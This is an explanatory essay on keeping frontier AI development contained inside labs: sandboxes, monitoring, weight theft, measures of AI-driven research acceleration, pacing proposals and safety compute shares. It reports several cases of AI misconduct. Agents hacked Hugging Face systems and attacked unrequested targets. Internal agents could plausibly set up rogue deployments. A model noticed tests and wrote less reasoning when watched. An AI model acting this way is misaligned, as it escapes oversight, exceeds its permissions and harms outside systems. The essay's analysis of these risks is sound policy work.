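# Keeping frontier AI development contained inside the labs, and the resources it takes

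## What contained development means and how fast the work inside labs is growing

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Contained development means that such a company trains, tests and uses its frontier models only in settings it controls, and withholds wider access until set conditions are met, such as a model passing certain safety tests.

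Developers have always kept unfinished models to themselves for a while, but more now happens during that time because labs have begun using their newest models to build the next ones. A model can therefore have large effects without ever reaching a customer. If this practice goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors, which in turn build better ones. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable, but that it could come before most institutions are ready for it.

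### What a lab has to keep in

Three different things can get out of a lab, and a safeguard for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The model itself may act where it should not. Labs now run models as agents that write and run code, open files and start other agents to help them. To limit what an agent can reach, developers put it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. They also monitor it, using automated systems and people to review what it does and the reasoning it writes out.

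Someone may also copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model without any of the developer's restrictions. A sandbox around the agents does little to stop a thief with an employee's password, so protecting weights looks more like ordinary computer security. Containing agents and protecting weights do overlap, because a model with enough access could in principle copy its own weights.

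Research knowledge is the hardest of the three to contain, because it sits in people's heads, chat messages and documents. It covers the methods and experimental results that a developer can use to build a strong model. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, study its internal data, but then removed much of the evidence from the published report. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He also accepted that the cuts make it harder for anyone else to check METR's work.

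### The stages of a model's life

A model first learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review).

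Current models usually write out their reasoning step by step before they answer or act. Human or automated monitors can read this text and may spot a bad plan before the model carries it out. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that such records make the work of AI systems easier to audit than the same work by people, although a model's written reasoning can leave things out.

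Each stage of a model's life cycle adds its own risks. The weights can be stolen as soon as the lab saves a first copy during training. Reinforcement learning also has the model act, often by running code, before anyone has fully tested it. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of the startup Hugging Face.

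Next, testers try to find the worst a model can do. To learn whether it can break into computers, they have to let it try, which puts more strain on the sandbox than routine work does. Testing can also involve outside evaluators, and every person with access to the model or its records is another way for something to leak.

The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and AI agents, before or without public release. The model works on real systems, such as the company's code and the training runs of its successors, and may have permissions that no customer's copy would have. METR examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside these companies could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that works on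 its own without any person knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. METR did not report that this had happened.

External release extends access to the general public, including people who want to misuse the model. In most releases, the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers use the model over the internet. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up control of the model, because it cannot recall the copies.

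Contained development holds back only external release. Training, testing and internal deployment still create exposure, which grows with the amount of work that models do inside the lab, so any estimate of how hard containment will be has to start with how fast that work is growing.

### The length of tasks that models can finish

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A twelve-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for twelve hours or that it reliably completes tasks of that length.

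According to Anthropic's essay, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours two years later. In that period the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

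Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR cannot determine a model's limit without enough tasks that the model fails. The longer tasks in the November update are a response to this problem.

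A more basic doubt is that most of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate and judging whether a result is good are large parts of research, so a long time horizon does not show that a model can do a researcher's job.

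Naam takes this objection further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that METR's curve greatly overstates what AI does in real work inside labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives this some support. It estimated that in October the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These figures suggest that the agents succeed about half the time on OpenAI tasks that would take a person a few hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. The comparison is loose because the two numbers come from different models and different tasks, but a gap this large is hard to explain by method alone.

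OpenAI's figures for March were 23% on the shorter tasks and 13% on the longer ones, so success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months and success on the longer ones more than doubled. Naam contends that growth looks much slower than forecast when the threshold is 80% success instead of 50%. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have handed over a different mix of tasks as the models improved. If they now hand over harder ones, the success rates understate the gain.

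### How much of the research AI does

In September Anthropic published an index of how much a lab relies on a model to do tasks, as distinct from the model's ability to do them. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic means level 4 when it says that Claude "leads" the work.

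Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, which it sorted into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having Claude grade its own share of the work and the lack of a standard method, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for grading error to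 explain, but the exact level is less reliable than the upward trend.

Anthropic also counted its agents, and in August about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. The count measures how much activity the company has to watch, but not how much of that activity is useful.

OpenAI instead measures running time in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of continuous work by an AI agent. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June agents had still worked fewer hours than people. OpenAI's November update reported 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких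 исследовательских задач* (2026).

An agent-workday is not worth a human workday. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds one to the count. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported OpenAI's own warning that such figures are easier to collect than to interpret. The agents' usefulness also varies greatly by job. They succeeded on their own in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 29% when building environments for training and testing models, and in 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. Most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came from people.

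Researchers nonetheless value the agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. At OpenAI's public prices, the cost of the median researcher's use rose from more than $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October.

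### Whether progress itself is faster

All this activity could in theory produce little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, tries to measure the result. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with data that Anthropic does not publish, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index combining scores on many benchmarks, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement is less precise, and it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, according to extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential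 RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons METR gave for why the estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

The cause of the speedup is less certain. METR's best guess is that about 80% of it comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind this estimate from the public version, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's number. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

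In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures, estimating that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would not move twelve times as fast, because research also needs computing power, and a researcher who writes code in a tenth of the time still has to wait for the experiment to run. A July note on productivity at Anthropic (METR, 2026) includes a guess that a lab's overall pace doubles when its researchers become about 3.5 times as productive.

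In the extracts that thezvi quotes, METR also thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Its finding about training compute does not show how much the computing power used for smaller experiments before a training run contributed. AI use and computing power are also hard to separate as causes, because agents run on a lab's computing power and start some of the experiments that use it. The cause matters for forecasts. If computing power is the main cause, the pace depends on how quickly a lab can obtain chips, but if AI use is, each better model speeds up work on the next.

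The estimate also matters for containment, because Anthropic has tied its safeguards to how much AI speeds up its research. The company's threshold is the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, as Rodriguez explains. In August Anthropic reported that it had not reached this threshold. METR judged that the public version of that report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

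Faster research also needs more supervision. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions in an hour than people do, and someone or something has to review them. Agents could narrow the gap by freeing people to review or by doing some of the reviewing themselves. But if a lab spends the time it saves on capability research, which makes models able to do more, the gap widens.

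The dispute over contained development is about two questions. The first is whether a lab can keep its models' actions, their weights and its own research knowledge inside while tens of thousands of agents work there and the models improve at this rate. The second is how much staff, computing power and time a lab must devote to containment. In a sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety work about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development.

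## The labs' case for layered safeguards and a slower pace

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI think a lab can keep frontier AI under control if it uses several safeguards at once and slows development whenever those safeguards fall behind its models. They call this slowing "pacing". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the term spread in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development.

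### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case in two essays in 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November.

Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how the developer tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what happens inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei accepts that no choices can bring the risk to zero, but believes the right ones can make it "very small".

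One company's safety practices change little unless other companies adopt them. Amodei uses "Race to the Top" to mean that competition can push rivals to copy good practices, not that developers should hurry to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

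In September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same" (quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, applauded both commitments but reports that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

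Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works best for a company in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In October Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety, listed things Anthropic had done that seemed at odds with its message, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards and its support for SB 53, a California AI safety law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The two lists don't settle the matter, because nobody has measured whether Anthropic has raised its rivals' standards by more than it has raised their speed.

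Two developments persuaded Amodei that good practice was no longer enough without a slower pace. AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had also attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a group of more capable agents with the same faults could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

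Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when others first proposed one. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people much, so researchers had little to study. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models do show these behaviors. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment (making models behave as people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

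He still rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are great. He also believes developers can build AI safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### OpenAI's version

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reached a similar position shortly before Amodei's first essay. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) notes that a model's behaviour comes from training, not piece-by-piece design, and that nobody has a good theory of how a model will apply what it learned in new situations. Pachocki therefore thinks that checking whether alignment has worked is arguably more important at present than the alignment methods themselves.

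OpenAI's main check is to read a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. The company tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of it. Pachocki reports that the check is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything out.

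Pachocki concludes that labs should scale up models only as far as their confidence in safety allows. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had shared standards. He does not want labs to stop, because safety methods have tended to come out of general progress, as chain-of-thought monitoring did once reasoning models existed. He also expects that people will need strong AI to defend themselves against other AI.

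In November he proposed a number on which labs could base a limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Take a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), and let p be the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. The log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p over all N tokens)

A lower score means better prediction, and 0 would be perfect. OpenAI measures the score on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* report the scores at which new abilities appeared. The middle column converts each score into the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming natural logarithms.

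| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities expected, of unknown kind |

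Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits in advance because small changes in the score have come with large changes in ability. Labs would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes his call for an industry standard that "specifies a first limit on development", with further limits to follow.

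Pachocki acknowledges that labs' perplexity scores are hard to compare because labs use different training data and test sets. He also notes that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a lab could stay within the limit and still build a much stronger model. He therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. A cap on computing power, the obvious alternative, has a similar weakness. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers perplexity much better than compute for this purpose, because much of the labs' recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

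On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed another kind of limit, a ceiling on how much smarter than people AI may become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might be beyond human control because people could not understand it. Altman and Brockman would raise the ceiling as safety methods improve and as people's own capabilities grow. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They think the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model. They write that society must decide how far AI should eventually exceed human intelligence.

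### Waiting periods or capability limits

The two companies would slow AI down at different points. Amodei wants labs to wait a set time before using a new model to build stronger ones. He compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, with an exemption for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

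A waiting period slows each step but sets no stopping point. Under OpenAI's proposal, a lab could move as fast as it liked up to the limit, then would have to wait there until its safeguards were good enough. A lab could do both, and the companies' positions overlap. Amodei would also let a government agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, although he proposes no values for those thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Pachocki wrote in September that safety standards should be widely mandatory.

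The two proposals differ more clearly on what happens once safety has caught up. Amodei's thresholds would no longer hold a lab back, but Altman and Brockman's ceiling still could, because they worry about people losing control even of an AI that behaves well.

Outsiders would struggle to check either rule. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Cold War treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions. Outsiders can't see perplexity either. This is one reason the promise to admit embedded evaluators matters to both plans.

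### The argument as premises

Taken together, the two companies' case rests on six premises. Four of them are empirical, meaning that evidence could show them to be false.

1. The size of the risk depends on how people build, guard and govern AI. (A judgement about the nature of the risk.)
2. Stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, so the choice is between more and less careful development. (A political and moral judgement.)
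3. Labs can test their safeguards against the models that those safeguards must hold. (Empirical.)
4. Labs will find faults before the faults cause irreversible harm. (Empirical.)
5. Labs will slow down when safeguards lag, or governments will make them. (Empirical.)
6. The leading labs can afford a slowdown of some months, and this gives safety work enough time. (Empirical.)

If all six are true, labs can keep frontier development contained while making progress. Amodei wants binding rules to secure the fifth, because a single company that ignored a voluntary standard could endanger everyone.

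Using several safeguards makes it easier to believe that labs will catch faults in time. If alignment training, monitoring and a sandbox each failed to stop one dangerous act in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one act in a thousand would get past all three. The protection is much weaker if a single cause can defeat several safeguards at once, and there is already evidence of such a cause. Researchers testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found that it could tell about half the time that it was in a test, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). It also wrote out much less of its reasoning after being told that a person was reading. A model that notices when people are watching is harder to test and monitor. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

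Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models become more aware of evaluations. He hopes to offset this partly with monitors that read a model's internal activity as well as its words. So for the strongest models, it is already in doubt whether labs can test their safeguards. OpenAI's proposal responds to this problem with its first limit, which would hold labs back until they could monitor their models properly again.

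The Hugging Face incident supports the claim that faults show up early. The agents did little damage, nobody was hurt, and researchers could study what happened. But Amodei forecasts that a similar failure could be catastrophic in only six to twelve months. Pachocki also says that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity scores, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities to appear. A lab is unlikely to find a fault early in an ability it does not know to look for.

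Judging by the labs' own figures, a few months would probably not be enough. In September Amodei said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November he wrote that the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. US labs therefore could not slow down for a year or two and keep their lead unless Chinese labs slowed down as well.

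ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind US labs, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Chinese labs learn from American models and from methods that American labs have already shown to work, so they would have less to copy if US labs slowed down. US labs might therefore be able to slow down for longer than their current lead suggests.

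Even so, it may fall far short. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland and Amodei disagree about how hard it is to align a superintelligence, and no measurement yet shows who is right.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that getting from the start of full self-improvement to the most dangerous level of capability will take six more generations of Claude. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, which Häggström thinks is absurdly short, would then add at most 84 days in total. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would add at most 360 to 540 days, or about a year to a year and a half, which falls within the extra time he asked for. The real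 gain would be smaller, because researchers would keep using older models during each wait.

### Whether careful operation is enough

Mowshowitz accuses Amodei of assuming that "operational excellence" and moderate caution can make AI safe enough. He agrees that careless developers make the risks worse and that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks making superintelligence safe is much harder than running a lab well, and he finds no explanation in Amodei's November essay of why developers can do it. He also doesn't see why Anthropic would realize in time that it couldn't, and then stop. If he is right, the Race to the Top is a bad strategy, because it draws other companies towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practice, and he considers even Anthropic's practice "woefully inadequate".

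Good operation is only one part of the labs' plan. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei would spend the extra time on four things. One is operational work to fix weaknesses in monitoring, sandboxes, data management and training environments. The other three are research problems in alignment, better testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside models).

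A stronger answer is that the labs need not know in advance that these problems have solutions. Amodei suggests checkpoints where, once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. If the evidence never came, the developer could not go on. Pachocki's limits would similarly make labs wait for a monitoring method they do not yet have. Altman and Brockman accept that this could rule out superintelligence, and write that OpenAI would rather never build it than build it in a way that gives up human control.

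This answers the charge that the labs assume success, but only if the checkpoints are real. Someone has to set the levels, and someone has to judge the evidence even when the model may know it is being tested. Anthropic's record also weakens Amodei's promise to stop. Calvin's list included the latest version of the company's safety policy, which dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

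According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks that people can stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, but that on the current path they will quickly lose control. Barak says that avoiding this would require a cap on the rate of progress, but he does not know a good way to set one. Pachocki expects AI to speed up safety research too, but probably not enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining. A lab that honoured its checkpoints would therefore have to wait for the safety research to finish.

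## The argument that safety research needs resources equal to capability research

How long a lab would have to wait depends partly on how much it puts into safety research, which aims to make models behave as intended and to detect or limit harm when they do not. Critics inside and outside the labs think labs put in far too little. The boldest want safety research to get the same resources and urgency as capability research.

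### Why a small safety effort falls behind

Each new model needs new safety work, because a method that worked on the last model may not work on the next. For example, Pachocki says chain-of-thought monitoring is getting weaker as OpenAI's models improve. Researchers can't do all of this work in advance, because they have to see how a new model behaves before they can ask why.

Capability research speeds itself up because each better model helps to build the next. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reads the July 2026 staff letter on pacing as claiming that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research. Safety researchers use the same models but may gain less from them. A capability researcher can often test an idea by checking a benchmark score, but no benchmark shows whether a model will still behave well once it has a real chance to do harm. Xerxes, a safety researcher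 at Google DeepMind, made this point when signing the letter, in a statement included in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

Suppose a new generation of models arrives every six months and takes six months to make safe, so safety research just keeps up. Then AI doubles the speed of capability research but makes safety research only one and a half times as fast. Generations now arrive every three months and each needs four months of safety work, so the safety team falls another month behind with each one. When it finishes work on the sixth generation, the ninth is arriving.

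Compute matters more as agents take over the research, because automated researchers need chips to run on. A lab's safety share (the fraction of its research resources that goes to safety research) then also determines how many automated safety researchers it has.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that AI helps safety research less than capability research. thezvi quotes a commenter who was "shocked" by how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers the commenter knew. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, a small safety effort doesn't fall further behind with each generation, and the case for more spending depends on whether today's effort is enough. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track.

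### Money, status and urgency

People who ask for parity may want equal money and compute, equal talent and status, or equal urgency. A lab could give safety research any one of these without the others.

Money and compute are the easiest resources to count, but the total depends on whether it includes only a lab's research or everything the lab does.

Talent means who does the safety research, and status means whether anyone listens to them. A lab can give its safety team plenty of chips and still assign its best researchers to the next model. Status also affects budgets, because teams in a lab compete for the same chips and each needs someone senior to argue for it.

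Urgency covers deadlines, the authority to stop a training run, and early access to new models. A safety team with no say over the release date gets only the time the capability team leaves it. Fixing this can take very little compute. The AI Futures Project suggests limiting labs' AI research to models that finished training at least nine months earlier, ideally with an exemption for testing, monitoring and safety research. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, nine months is two and a half doublings, so safety researchers would have help from models that can finish tasks nearly six times as long as the older models can. The group would drop the exemption if it made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. It also suggests that each lab give a named person the power to withdraw a model from internal use when there is evidence that it is misaligned.

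### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a fixed share for safety in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). It committed 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then scale up its work with huge amounts of compute, so the plan depended on having the compute.

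The wording let OpenAI keep its promise while giving the new team much less than a fifth of its compute. The 20% was a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and the promise did not cover anything it bought later. If a lab's compute doubles every year, a fifth of its 2023 stock is a tenth of the total in 2024 and a fortieth in 2026. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not to the new team alone. It called the team its main research bet but expected many others to contribute, so it could have counted their work toward the 20% too.

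*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI gave it far less in its quarterly compute budgets, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One of them said that nobody had ever explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

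The team's lack of influence was also part of the problem. Sutskever sat on the board that fired Altman in November 2023, and he never returned to work after Altman got his job back. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win it compute. Five sources thought the shortage got worse after the firing, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

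Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI had to keep increasing its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on rigorously testing the models OpenAI was building than on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. This disagreement about what safety research is for affects the share of resources counted as safety research, which will be higher at a lab that includes product testing.

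In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that people like Sutskever had wanted to spend significant resources on safety and people like Altman had not. Hinton was an outsider to OpenAI, though he had once taught Sutskever.

### The call for a third

The day before Kahn's report appeared, *Science* published the source of the best-known number in this debate. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use, which they described as comparable to what those organisations spend on capabilities.

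The 25 authors estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They argued that developers can make models more capable by training bigger ones with more compute, but can't fix safety problems that way. They acknowledged that money might not be enough, because some problems might need breakthroughs and nobody knew whether technical work could solve them in time.

The proposed one-third share covers far more than OpenAI's 20% did. Besides alignment, it includes research on bias, tests for dangerous capabilities, and defences against misuse. A lab could therefore reach it without spending much on controlling superintelligence.

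Hinton has since told CBS News, in 2025, that "like a third" of the companies' computing power should go to safety research. CBS asked the labs how much of their compute they used for it, and none gave a number.

The July 2026 staff letter does not say what share of resources should go to safety, although two of its signatories, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind and Dawn Song of Meta, had also signed the one-third proposal. Some signatories asked for more than the letter did. One of them, an OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy, said in a statement that recent events showed the need for more alignment resources than people had thought. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi and reproduced the statement, thinks that all the labs are "massively underinvesting" and that moving resources to safety would be in their own interest. Jon Benton made a similar complaint about AI companies when leaving Anthropic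 that autumn, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

Groups that design rules for the labs tend to specify exact shares of compute. The AI Futures Project would eventually require labs to use at least 25% of their compute for safety research and at least 70% for serving customers, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead limits capability research directly, cutting it in one example from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%.

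These demands are hard to compare because they take shares of different things. The table below applies them to one imaginary lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The starting split comes from Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also assumes that the pace of capability research varies with the square root of its compute:

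pace = √(new capability share ÷ old capability share)

The table treats a third of the research budget as a third of research compute.

| Demand | Safety | Capability | Customers | Pace of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 50% | 45% | 100% |
| Bengio and colleagues: a third of research | 18% | 37% | 45% | 86% |
| Equal shares | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45% | 74% |
| Hinton: a third of all compute | 33% | 22% | 45% | 66% |
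| AI Futures Project: 25% safety, 70% customers | 25% | 5% | 70% | 32% |

Equal shares would give safety researchers five and a half times as much compute and slow capability research by about a quarter. If the lab instead left capability research alone and took the compute from customers, it would have none left to serve them. A lab like this one therefore can't give safety research equal compute without slowing capability research.

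### How spending and slowing replace each other

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has a simple model of how the two fit together. It has three "security factors": safety progress, the ability to develop more capable AI safely; risk evaluation, the ability to judge how dangerous a further step would be; and capability restraint, the ability to hold back when that step is too dangerous.

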